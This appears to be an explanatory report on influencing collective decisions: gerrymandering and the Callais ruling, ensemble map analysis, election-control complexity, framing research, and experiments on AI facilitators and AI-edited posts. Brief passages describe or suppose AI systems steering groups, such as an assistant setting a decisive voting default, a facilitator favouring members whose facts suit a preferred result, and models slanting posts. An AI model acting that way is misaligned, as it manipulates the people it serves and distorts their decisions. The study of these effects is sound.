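| Map | Votes for X in each district | Votes for Y in each district | Seats for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 |
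| Proportional | 8, 8, 2, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 8, 9, 9 | 2 |
| Drawn for X | 6, 6, 6, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 4, 9, 9 | 3 |

With 40% of the votes, X can win no seats, its proportional share or a majority, depending on how the districts are drawn. The map drawn for X puts 18 of Y's supporters into two districts, which Y wins 9 to 1, and divides the other 12 among three districts, which Y loses 6 to 4. Mapmakers call these techniques *packing* and *cracking*. X needs only 18 of the 50 votes for its majority, six in each of three districts. With larger districts, and more of them, the share it needs falls towards a quarter, because it needs just over half the votes in just over half the districts.

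The map drawn for X is also fragile. If three Y supporters who hadn't planned to vote turn out in one of the districts X would have won 6 to 4, Y wins it 7 to 6. A party that wants as many seats as possible has to spread its supporters thinly, which leaves it exposed to shifts in opinion or turnout.

### Vote dilution in American law

In US law, "vote dilution" has a narrower meaning, which concerns race. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 bans voting practices that give members of a racial or language minority less opportunity than other voters to elect the representatives they want. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) explains that, from 1986, people who challenged a map had to show that the minority was large and compact enough to form a majority in a district, that its members voted alike, and that white voters usually voted together to defeat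 its candidates. If they showed this, and the wider circumstances also showed unequal access, a court could order a new district in which the minority was the majority. Challengers didn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) changed this on 29 April 2026. After the 2020 census, Louisiana drew six congressional districts, one of them with a Black majority. A federal judge found that Section 2 probably required a second, and the legislature created one. Other voters then sued, arguing that the new map sorted people by race. The Supreme Court agreed with them by 6 votes to 3, and held that Section 2 applies only when the evidence supports a "strong inference" of intentional discrimination. Challengers must now:

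- produce an alternative map with an additional majority-minority district, drawn without using race, that meets all the state's lawful goals equally well, including partisan ones;
- show that voters divide by race in a way that party loyalty doesn't explain;
- focus on present-day, intentional discrimination.

Dilution can only be measured against some idea of what a group's voting power should have been. The majority's baseline is the chance a group of voters gets when the state applies its own permitted criteria. Since federal courts treat partisan advantage as a permitted criterion, a map that weakens Black voters because they vote for Democrats can be lawful. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent called proof of a racial motive "nearly impossible", because a state can defend its map by saying it sought partisan advantage. Pamela Karlan, a law professor writing in Just Security, objected that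 Congress amended Section 2 in 1982 to cover results as well as intentions. The majority reasoned that Section 2 enforces the Fifteenth Amendment, which bans only intentional discrimination, and that Congress can't use an enforcement law to expand the right.

The decision soon affected other cases. It undid a ruling that would have led to special elections for Mississippi's supreme court under new districts (Bedillion, 2026, *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win*). In August, a federal appeals court told a lower court to reconsider a 2023 ruling against Georgia's maps, according to *Citing Callais, appeals court overturns Black voters’ redistricting win in Georgia* (Rice).

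### Counting the same votes on thousands of maps

It is hard to judge a district map by comparing seats with votes, because a party whose supporters are concentrated in cities may win few seats even when nobody drew the map to hurt it. Researchers therefore compare the real map with a large set of alternative maps, called an *ensemble*.

Researchers start with precincts, the small areas in which officials count votes. A computer randomly joins these into districts to produce many plans, keeping only those that meet chosen rules, such as that districts have equal population, are each in one piece and are reasonably compact. The researchers then add up the votes from past elections under each plan. The voters, their preferences and their ballots are the same every time, so any difference in seats comes from the map. If nearly all the plans give a party five seats and the real map gives it three,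 the state's geography and the chosen rules are unlikely to explain the difference.

In 2016, Republican legislators in North Carolina drew a map for the state's 13 congressional seats and said openly that they wanted 10 Republicans and 3 Democrats, which is what they got. According to Justice Kagan's dissent in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), an expert witness used a computer to draw 3,000 maps that followed the legislature's other criteria but ignored party. Based on votes from past elections, all 3,000 would have elected at least one more Democrat than the real map, and 77% would have elected three or four more. The challengers still lost because the majority held that federal courts have no legal standard for deciding when partisan mapmaking goes too far.

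Researchers can also use ensembles to estimate the effect of a rule. Kenny, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Weakening the Voting Rights Act reduces minority representation and electoral competition*, compared two national ensembles that differed only in whether the maps had to satisfy the Voting Rights Act as courts read it before *Callais*. They counted "minority-opportunity districts", where minority voters' preferred party generally wins and minority voters make up most of its winning coalition. Without the old requirements, the national total of these districts fell by only about 1.9, and Republicans gained about 1.1 seats on average, with a lot of uncertainty. Many minority voters live so close together that maps drawn without regard to race or party often keep them in one district anyway.

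The results were very different when the computer drew maps to maximize safe seats for the party in charge of each state. Those maps had about 15 fewer minority-opportunity districts than existing maps, a fall of roughly half, and 24 fewer competitive seats. This suggests that the old rules mattered most as a limit on partisan mapmakers.

### Disputes about the method

The rules for drawing the comparison maps are the most contested part because they can determine the result. In *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), which involved more than two million computer-drawn maps, Alabama argued that courts should compare its map with the typical number of majority-minority districts on maps drawn without regard to race. The Supreme Court refused to require this. *Callais* didn't adopt Alabama's benchmark, but it requires challengers' maps to be drawn without regard to race and to meet the state's political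 goals. The second condition can keep the comparison from detecting an effect. If North Carolina's 3,000 maps had all been required to elect 10 Republicans, comparing them with the real map could not have shown that it lost Democrats any seats.

An ensemble of maps shows what is typical under a set of rules, not everything that is possible. Mislove, Fauci and Mattei (2025), professors of mathematics and computer science at Tulane University, told the Supreme Court in *Callais* that algorithms designed to balance several criteria could produce a map that remedied any Section 2 violation in Louisiana without giving race undue weight. A map found this way may be lawful even if it rarely or never appears in a random sample, so rarity alone doesn't show that anything is wrong with it. The sample may also be skewed, because a state has far too many possible maps to list, and a sampling method that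 picks some kinds too often will give a distorted idea of what is normal.

Counting the same votes on every map also assumes that the map doesn't affect how people vote. A new map can change who runs, where campaigns spend their money and who votes. The 2026 midterms may be an example. According to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026), ten states had new congressional maps, which improved the Republicans' chances in 16 seats and the Democrats' in six. But the election law scholar Travis Crum, quoted in *WashU Expert* (Schoenherr, 2026), says Republicans failed to make the gains they expected in four of the six Southern states that redrew their maps after *Callais*. He thinks this is because the ruling angered Black voters, who turned out in very large numbers. Republicans did badly across the country, so a general swing against them may explain part of the shortfall. If Crum is right,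 the regrouping changed the votes themselves, and a recount of old votes on the new maps would have overstated what the mapmakers could gain.

An ensemble is therefore better for explaining a past result than for predicting the next one. Kenny and colleagues describe their maps as a benchmark, not as forecasts of what states will enact. They also caution that a minority-opportunity district is an imperfect measure, because minority voters' preferred candidate may lose the primary there, and minority voters in other districts may win by joining with other voters.

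### Does difficulty of computation protect elections?

Some theorists hoped that the difficulty of the mathematics would protect elections where the law didn't. In 1992 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick asked how hard it is to plan successful control, the voting theorists' term for changing an election's structure to change its result. The difficulty depends on the voting rule. Under plurality voting, adding or deleting voters is easy to plan because an attacker only has to compare totals, as in the calculation of 17 fakes.

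Choosing a limited number of voters to add so that the attacker's candidate wins is NP-hard if the winner has to be a Condorcet winner. The candidate then has to beat every rival head to head, and a voter who helps against one rival may hurt against another.

That protection depends on the attacker having to choose among real voters, whose rankings are fixed. An attacker who can invent voters avoids this problem, because each fake ballot that ranks the favourite first gains it one vote against every rival. If the favourite's worst one-to-one defeat is by 16 votes, 17 such ballots are enough for it to beat every rival one-to-one, however many candidates there are.

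NP-hardness also describes only the worst cases. A method may still work quickly on the elections people actually hold, and many of the hard problems become easy when there are few voters, as Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues found for control by adding or deleting candidates. Drawing the best possible map for a party is NP-hard in general too, yet Kenny and colleagues used computers to produce strongly partisan maps for the whole country. Those maps may not be the best available to each party, but a party can gain seats without the best possible map.

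Attackers face more serious obstacles than the computation. They may not know how people will vote, and they need the means to carry out the plan, such as accounts that a survey company will accept, a list of phone numbers or a majority in the legislature. Identity checks and rules about who draws the districts make those means harder to get under any voting rule.

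## Does framing change beliefs, or only the choice?

*Framing* means presenting the same choice so that different considerations carry weight. People choose differently even though the options stay the same and nobody has to learn a new fact. This makes framing harder to classify than redrawing a district, which leaves voters' opinions alone, or giving voters a misleading memo, which changes their opinions.

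### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 Americans, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first, certain programme. Another 155 people read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. The programmes were the same, but 22% of this group chose the certain one.

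In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and each further life adds less to the feeling than the one before. As an illustration, suppose the felt value of lives grows with the square root of their number. Saving 200 people for certain then scores 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 scores 8.2, so the certain option looks better. Counted as losses, 400 certain deaths score −20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths scores −16.3, so the gamble looks less bad. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities.) Both calculations use the same facts about the disease.

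Readers may not have held the same beliefs, though. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and someone could take it to mean at least 200. That person would expect more survivors than someone who read that 400 people would die. Researchers could check by asking participants how many deaths they expected under each programme.

Another of the paper's problems is closer to agenda control. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and one between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which add up to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which is better whatever happens because it gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When 86 other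 people saw the two pairs already added up, all of them chose the better one. A committee that votes on two motions separately can make the same mistake, so a chair who decides whether to combine them controls the framing as well as the agenda.

### Values and weights

Political arguments rarely hold the facts constant. Slothuus (2008), in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, distinguishes *equivalency frames*, which present the same information in logically equivalent words, from *issue frames*, which emphasise one aspect of a question over others. Politicians and journalists mostly use issue frames.

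Political psychologists often model their effect by treating an attitude as a weighted sum:

attitude = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each *v* is how good or bad the person thinks a proposal is on one consideration, and each *w* is how much that consideration counts. For example, someone deciding whether a city should give an extremist group a rally permit might rate the permit +4 for free speech and −5 for public safety. In this model, framing changes the weights (*w*) and persuasion changes the values (*v*).

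| | Free speech (value × weight) | Public safety (value × weight) | Attitude to the permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | +4 × 0.7 | −5 × 0.3 | +1.3 |
| After framing | +4 × 0.3 | −5 × 0.7 | −2.3 |
| After persuasion | +2 × 0.7 | −5 × 0.3 | −0.1 |

The persuader in the last row has convinced the person that the permit would do less for free speech than they thought. Someone who asks only "Do you support the permit?" sees support turn into opposition both times and can't tell the cases apart.

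A small change in the weights can reverse the person's choice. With these values, the person supports the permit as long as the weight on free speech is above five-ninths, so lowering that weight from 0.6 to 0.5 makes them oppose the permit.

Experiments on news coverage of a Ku Klux Klan rally support the idea that frames work by changing how much weight people give to different considerations. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997), in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, showed participants one of two local news stories about the rally. Those who saw it presented as a free speech issue were more tolerant of the Klan than those who saw it presented as a disruption of public order. The stories also changed how important participants thought public order was, but not how readily the two ideas came to mind, so the effect doesn't seem to come from reminding people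 of one of them. A second experiment, with a simulated electronic news service, gave the same results. *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects*, by the same researchers, distinguishes framing from traditional theories of persuasion, which focus on belief change.

Slothuus doubts that the distinction between changing beliefs and changing only the choice is so clear. Some viewers may never have thought of a rally as a threat to public order. The news story gives them a new reason to oppose it, while other viewers only feel more strongly about a reason they already had.

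Slothuus gave Danish students one of two newspaper articles about a bill to cut welfare benefits. One emphasised getting people into jobs and the other emphasised poverty. A control group read about something else. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for the bill was 0.55 after the jobs article, 0.36 after the poverty article and 0.44 in the control group.

Slothuus asked separately how important various considerations were and why people end up on welfare. Readers of the jobs article gave more importance to work incentives (0.78 versus 0.70) and blamed recipients more for their situation (0.46 versus 0.39). Accounting for both kinds of answer reduced the gap in support between the two groups from 0.19 to 0.11. The frames therefore seem to have worked partly by changing how much weight readers gave to considerations and partly by changing their beliefs.

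The quotes in the articles may explain the readers' beliefs. Both articles gave the same information about the bill, but the officials they quoted disagreed about welfare recipients. In the jobs article, the employment minister said that some people categorically refuse to take a job. In the poverty article, the leader of an association of social services managers said that most recipients were highly motivated. A reader who blamed recipients more after the jobs article may have believed the minister, which is ordinary persuasion. Slothuus also measured importance and blame only after people had read the articles, so some may have adjusted those answers to fit an opinion they had just formed.

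### Hearing both sides

In most of these experiments, people saw one frame at a time, but in politics opponents usually offer a competing one. Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) that competition changes frames' influence without eliminating it, and that a frame's strength matters more than how often people hear it.

In the rally example, someone who hears both frames might weight each consideration at 0.5. Their attitude is then −0.5, between the two one-sided results. But they started at +1.3, so hearing both sides hasn't restored their original opinion. Briefly mentioning the other side may have little effect either. Each of Slothuus's articles included the opposing argument in a sentence or two, and the emphasis still made a difference.

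A framing effect doesn't show that someone reasoned badly. After reviewing the evidence, Druckman (2001) concluded that citizens mostly use frames "in a competent and well-reasoned manner", with some isolated exceptions. A resident who hadn't thought about crowd safety may be right to give it more weight after reading about it.

### Raising a new dimension

Raising a new dimension, a tactic Riker called heresthetic, means giving weight in the weighted sum to a consideration that had little or none. Senator Magnuson did this in the nerve gas debate by bringing up the Senate's powers.

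Drew and Fahey (2018), in *Framing unpopular policies and creating policy winners*, think introducing a new dimension to a choice is often easier than persuasion, because it doesn't ask people to admit that they were wrong. They describe how Australia's conservative government kept losing arguments over cuts to school funding until 2017, when it presented cuts to elite schools as a matter of fairness. This is a plausible example, but the evidence is weak. Nobody put the same bill to the public under the old description, and cuts aimed at elite schools may have been more popular whatever the government called them.

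Some dimensions are also harder to argue against than others. In *The Heresthetic of Local Government Amalgamation*, Drew, Endo and Noguchi compare two ways of arguing for mergers between local councils. Critics can check a claim that a merger will save money, but it is much harder to measure whether a larger council will have better leaders or plan better for its region. A politician looking for a dimension that works has to try several, and Drew and Fahey point out that each attempt uses up media time and public attention. A chatbot could use less of both by trying a different dimension in each private conversation, although tailoring arguments to individuals made them only slightly more persuasive in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

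### Defaults and ballot wording

A *default* is what happens if someone makes no choice. It can affect a result without any argument. Suppose the charity's five trustees vote on the sale by email, and the assistant adds a rule that anyone who doesn't reply by Friday counts as voting to keep the building. The treasurer, who favours the sale, is travelling and misses the email. The sale fails by 3 votes to 2. If silence had counted as support, it would have passed by the same margin. The default works through how the votes are counted, so it has an effect even if nobody reads the rule.

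Defaults also affect people who do read them. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% remained donors when they had to opt out, and 79% chose to donate when there was no default. This suggests that the opt-in default lowered agreement more than the opt-out default raised it.

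People may keep a default because changing it takes effort, or because they see it as a recommendation. The second reason involves a belief, which researchers can detect by asking participants what they think the person who set the default would advise. Google DeepMind's manipulation study doesn't cover either effect, because it excluded nudges.

Ballot wording can matter in a similar way. For the 2014 independence referendum, the Scottish government first proposed the question "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The United Kingdom's Electoral Commission tested it and recommended dropping "Do you agree", which it thought could lead people towards "yes". The final ballot asked "Should Scotland be an independent country?" A confusing question can do more damage than a leading one. If a ballot asks whether to repeal a ban, people who oppose the ban have to vote "yes",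 and some may vote "no" by mistake. Their opinion of the ban hasn't changed, but they have a false belief about what their vote will do.

### Belief or procedure?

On one view, framing counts as belief change because it works inside a person's head. The weights are part of what someone believes and wants (*b* in the notation for the trustees' vote), and belief change also covers what a person favours. Slothuus measured opinions before and after the articles, and average support among readers of the jobs article rose from 0.44 to 0.54. On this view, their beliefs changed even if they learned no new facts. An evaluator could then detect framing with the before-and-after ratings that most manipulation tests already use.

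Those ratings can miss a frame that appears only on the ballot. Suppose researchers ask voters about a proposal in neutral words before and after a referendum and get the same answers both times. Loaded words on the ballot could still have changed how people voted.

On the other view, framing is part of the decision procedure, because whoever writes the question controls how the choice is presented to every voter. An evaluator would then randomly assign voters different wordings and compare the results. Researchers can compare district maps by recounting old votes, but that wouldn't work here, because a ballot marked under one wording doesn't show how the same person would have voted under another. Random assignment is little use with only five trustees, so the evaluator would need many similar committees.

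Framing appears to change beliefs in some cases and only the choice in others. In the disease problem, the effect seems to depend on how the question is worded, which suggests that only the choice changes. A newspaper reader may carry an opinion formed by an article's framing into a vote whose question somebody else wrote, which looks like belief change. A useful test is whether the effect persists when the person answers a differently worded question.

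### How to tell framing from persuasion

Evaluators can separate these possibilities with a few questions. For the rally, "How likely is violence?" measures a factual belief, and "How much should public safety count?" measures the weight given to a consideration. Participants should answer both before and after they see the frame, ideally some days apart so that they don't just repeat their earlier answers. Slothuus left five to fourteen days between sessions, though the first session didn't include the questions about importance and blame.

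People tend to call everything important, so importance ratings leave little room to detect a change. Slothuus's participants, for example, rated the idea that nobody should live in poverty at 0.86 after one article and 0.91 after the other. A question about trade-offs may work better, such as how high the risk of violence would have to be before the city should refuse the permit. If that threshold falls while the person's estimate of the risk stays the same, the person is giving public safety more weight.

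The evaluator should also ask for a decision under each frame, and include a group that sees neither. Without that group, the evaluator can't tell which frame moved people when their answers differ. Another group should see both descriptions side by side. In Tversky and Kahneman's money problem, nobody chose the inferior option once they saw the combined results. This group should be people who haven't answered yet, because those who have may stick to their first answer to look consistent.

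The table gives the results to expect in the clearest cases.

| Check | New factual belief | New weights | Effect of the wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Answers change | No change | No change |
| Questions about importance or trade-offs | No change | Answers change | No change |
| Same decision later, in neutral words | Effect can last | Effect can last | Effect disappears |
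| Both descriptions side by side | Effect remains | Effect may shrink | Effect shrinks or disappears |

Real results will often be mixed, as they were in Denmark. A false belief should also persist when the wording changes but not after a convincing correction, so another way to identify persuasion is to correct the facts and ask again.

### Frames and language models

Researchers have tested language models on framing far more often than they have tested how machine-written frames affect people. A human experiment in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) used FrameRef, a dataset of claims with generated framings. These included emotional and sensationalist versions and appeals to authority or consensus. Participants made 2,400 judgements about whether a claim was true, half of them about false claims. How often they accepted false claims varied with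 the framing (p = 0.038), but their acceptance of true claims did not vary reliably (p = 0.23).

This is weak evidence that generated frames mislead people. The result for false claims only just passes the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Participants who knew the topic well also accepted false claims more often than chance when they read the original wording, so the new versions may not have made them more likely to do so. Because participants judged whether claims were true, the experiment measured factual beliefs, not weights. An assurance that most experts accept a claim gives the reader new evidence, even if the assurance is false.

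The study of 19 models by Hackenburg and colleagues offers a better test of model-written frames, because it included an instruction to use moral reframing, which was among the less successful instructions. But the researchers measured overall agreement, so the result can't show whether anyone weighed the considerations differently. No published experiment yet appears to have compared a human group's vote on a question written by a model with a vote on a neutral version.

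A model might slant such a question unintentionally, because its own answers depend on how the user asks. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models with questions that leaned towards one political side through a contested term or a built-in premise. Reversing the premise moved Mistral Large's stance by 2.21 points on a five-point scale when it answered in its own words, but by only 0.59 points when it chose from multiple-choice answers. An evaluator who used only multiple-choice questions would therefore underestimate how much a loaded premise changes what a user reads. If a chair describes a proposal in slanted terms and asks an assistant to draft the motion, the draft could repeat the slant.

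Testing frames on simulated voters would be cheaper than testing them on people, but models can be poor substitutes. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), a logically equivalent rewording raised the share of responses choosing one option from 4.3% to 68.8%, a larger shift than the 50 points in the original disease problem. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found almost no framing effect in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B unless the prompt named the classic experiment. When it did, the model chose the certain option 99.4% of the time if the prompt described gains and 37.5% of the time if it described losses. The model may have learned the experiment's expected result.

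Framing also matters when a model makes the choice itself. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) let models read cards with more details before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. The cards made the framing effect smaller in most models. But of the 18 combinations of model and card limit tested, only two brought the gap between the gain and loss wordings to within 10 percentage points. The gap was clearly larger than that in ten, and the other six were inconclusive. All six models answered without a reasoning stage. A 2026 study by Ge and colleagues, cited in the paper, found that reasoning models were largely insensitive to this kind of framing, so the risk in handing a decision to an AI agent may depend heavily on which model it uses.

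## What happens when an AI moderates or edits a discussion?

An AI moderator can frame a discussion without arguing for any option. It can repeat some proposals and not others, ask particular people to speak, and announce that the group seems to agree. An AI editor revises each person's words before anyone else reads them. Experiments show that AI moderators can change what people say they want, and that AI editors can change how readers see a writer's views. No experiment described here shows an AI moderator changing a group's decision while the members' preferences stay the same.

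### Dividing money among charities

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 846 people to divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. A few took part twice, so the study counts 879 participants. They worked online in groups of three, over three rounds with three different charities in each. In every round, each member divided the budget alone, discussed it as a group by text for five minutes, then divided it alone again.

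In the first part of the study, 68 groups each tried three AI facilitators (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini), all given the same short instruction to help the group agree on a split. In the second part, 225 groups had one round with no facilitator and two with Gemini, which used a different strategy each time. The *summarising* facilitator recapped people's views and pointed out where they agreed or differed. The *principles-based* facilitator checked for a list of problems, such as a member staying quiet or the group agreeing before anyone had given reasons, and stepped in when it found one. Both had instructions not to introduce ideas of their own.

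The table gives the main results of the second part. The agreement score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how closely the three members' allocations match.

| | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in agreement score | 7.1 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Share given to the Global Fund for Women | (baseline) | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
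| Inequality (variance in members' messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Words written by the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| "I felt heard", from 1 to 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither strategy raised agreement significantly. There was little room for improvement, because more than half of the discussions without a facilitator already ended in perfect agreement. But the Global Fund for Women received a smaller share under both strategies. An agreement score can't detect this, since three members who all give the fund 40% agree just as much as three who all give it 34%.

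Participants preferred the rounds with a facilitator, especially if they cared about how the money was spent. Many said this was because the facilitator had included everyone. But in ratings after each round, they reported feeling no more heard with a facilitator than without one. With a facilitator, group members also wrote slightly fewer messages, and their shares of the conversation were no more equal. Counting messages is a crude test of inclusion, though, because a summary that repeats a quiet member's point may get it noticed even if that member writes nothing more.

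### How repetition could move money

After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggested that facilitators turn unusual proposals into *anchors*, numbers that later judgements move towards. Suppose two members want to give a charity 40% and the third wants to give it 10%, an average of 30%. The facilitator sums up the discussion several times and mentions the 10% each time. If the first two members then lower their figures to 32%, the average falls to about 25%, even though nobody has made a new argument against the charity.

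One transcript from the first part shows something similar. A group was discussing two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One member had given the animal charities 40% each and the orphans 20%. Another had given the animal charities 50% each, but offered to change. Gemini repeated both splits and pointed out that the second could leave the orphans with 0%. When the first member began to favour the second split, Gemini asked the others to confirm it, and they did. But all three members had already said they favoured the animals, and Gemini also asked whether anyone wanted to keep a small amount for the orphans. The group might have chosen the same split without Gemini.

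The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, because the researchers never told a facilitator to leave out unusual proposals. Repetition also doesn't explain why the women's fund received less under both strategies, since an unusually high proposal can be an anchor too. The drop was larger with the principles-based facilitator, which mostly asked questions. Asking people to justify a donation may have changed their allocations in some other way.

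The analysis of individual charities was exploratory: the researchers hadn't designed the study to test effects on each one. Nine charities and two strategies allow 18 comparisons, of which about one should pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. The reported p-value for the women's fund is below 0.001, so it would remain significant after correcting for 18 comparisons. But members of a group influence each other, so if the test treated them as independent, the result looks more certain than it is. Parisi and colleagues also report that Gemini's groups in the first part gave more to an animal welfare charity than groups without a facilitator. This evidence is weaker because the first part had no groups without a facilitator, so Gemini's groups had to be compared with different people.

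The study had no human facilitator for comparison. A person who summarised the same discussions might have shifted just as much money. The sums were also small. Each group considered the women's fund in only one round, which controlled a third of the group's money. If all groups had counted equally, the two strategies together would have cost the fund about $65 of the $6,281 given away in the second part.

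### Did people's preferences change?

A group's decision in this experiment was the average of the allocations its members made after the discussion. The options, the participants and the averaging rule were the same with or without a facilitator, and the facilitator made no allocation. In the notation for the trustees' vote, only the votes (*v*) could differ, so the whole shift came from changes in what people said they wanted. A before-and-after survey could have detected the shift, since the two sets of allocations were themselves such a survey.

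However, the percentages people entered may not have been the ones they favoured. The researchers gave more weight to groups whose members agreed, and told participants so. Someone who still favoured 40% for the women's fund might have entered 30% because the others seemed to be settling on it. That person's vote would have changed without their belief changing, as in insincere voting. To tell whether beliefs had changed too, the researchers would have had to ask people after the discussion what they would give if agreement didn't matter.

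The study is therefore evidence that an AI facilitator can steer a group in a way that a consensus score doesn't detect, but not that it can change the result while preferences stay fixed.

Another of its transcripts comes closer to that. GPT-5 mini opened a discussion by offering three ready-made splits, much as a chair sets an agenda, and two of the three members later picked one of them. It then kept averaging everyone's proposals. When one member proposed 40-40-20 and added that the 20 was for the rainforest charity, GPT-5 mini counted this as 40 for the rainforest and 20 for aid to Sudan. Its combined proposal, made four seconds before time ran out, gave the rainforest 21% and Sudan 45%, when its own method should have given about 14% and 52%.

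The mistake didn't decide how the money was split, because the members then entered their own allocations. If the facilitator's figures had been used instead, about 7% of the budget would have moved from Sudan to the rainforest without any change in what the members wanted.

### When members know different things

Everyone in the charity experiment had the same information, and there was no right answer. Other researchers use a *hidden profile*, a task in which each member of a group knows only some of the facts and the group has to pool them to find the best option.

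Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave such a task to 1,475 people in 281 groups. The five members of each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. With one point for each good fact and minus one for each bad fact, Eldoron scored 6 and Myloria 2. But each member saw only some of the facts, chosen to make Myloria look best. Some groups had no help, some saw a single reminder to share information, and others had a facilitator, either another participant or GPT-4o.

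Groups facilitated by GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the groups without help. One reason may be that GPT-4o often called on people by name. It addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, while human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs.

The decisions didn't detectably improve. The best city won in 23% of the groups with GPT-4o, 31% of those without help, 30% of those with a human facilitator and 21% of those that saw the reminder. These differences could be due to chance. With about 70 groups of each kind, the plausible effect of GPT-4o compared with no help ranges from a fall of 23 percentage points to a rise of 7, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit or a considerable harm.

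The groups' main problem was how they weighed the facts. If the groups with GPT-4o had added up the points for the facts they mentioned, 63% would have chosen Eldoron. But they gave facts about Myloria much more weight than facts about Eldoron, perhaps because everyone initially preferred Myloria. An evaluator who measured only how much information people shared would have judged the facilitator a success.

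A newer experiment did find better decisions with an AI facilitator. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. The facilitator, GPT-5, had no information about the candidates beyond what people wrote in the chat. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of the groups with GPT-5 and 32.6% of the groups without it. The rate was the same whether GPT-5 wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

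The hiring task may have been easier to help with. Members had facts that pointed to different candidates, so the group had no shared wrong favourite to overcome. GPT-5 also sent messages when it judged that they would help, whereas GPT-4o had written every 90 seconds.

The scoring may also explain part of the improvement. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to be unanimous. If two members had the right answer, a facilitator could turn a failure into a success by helping to persuade the third, even though a majority vote would already have picked the right candidate. The groups whose members got private messages fit this explanation. They didn't reveal significantly more of the privately held facts about the right candidate, but they did just as well as the groups with a shared facilitator.

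In all these experiments, the researchers wanted the facilitator to help the group and did not give it a preferred result. A facilitator with a preferred result could call only on the member whose facts supported that result. This would still influence the outcome by changing beliefs, even if every message the facilitator wrote was neutral and true.

### AI-edited posts

For more than two years, LinkedIn offered users an AI tool for improving their posts, before dropping it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) examined how such tools might affect public opinion. They measured bias in what models write, then simulated how that bias could spread.

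Nine models drafted or improved posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to keep the original meaning. Software scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). On most topics, the models shifted the texts in a consistent direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The main analysis left out edits that reversed a text's stance, on the assumption that users wouldn't post them, so it measured how much stronger or weaker a stance became.

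The researchers also tested the instructions behind "Explain this post", a feature on the social network X that uses the model Grok to add context. They used 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Of Grok's claims about the pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post's position, compared with more than half for the pro-life posts. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed X's instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives". Another AI model classified the claims, and the posts dated from 2016, so the exact percentages may not apply to current posts.

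Everything about the effect on collective opinion comes from the simulation. In its equations, people repeatedly update their opinions by averaging their own starting opinion with the AI-edited opinions of those they follow:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average edited opinion of others

Here λ measures how stubborn a person is. Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.40, and the AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards 0.60. One round of editing shifts the average post by 0.02. But readers are influenced by the edited posts and write new ones, which the AI edits again. If everyone has equal influence and λ is 0.3, the average opinion settles at about 0.44, a shift nearly twice as large as the first. If λ is 0.1, it settles at about 0.49, nearly five times the first shift. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, the final shift was up to 8.9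 times the size of the one-off bias.

This part of the study was a simulation with no human participants, so it did not observe anyone changing their mind. The amplification follows from the assumption that readers move towards whatever they read. The simulation also includes no vote or other decision, so it describes how belief change might spread but not how a collective outcome might change.

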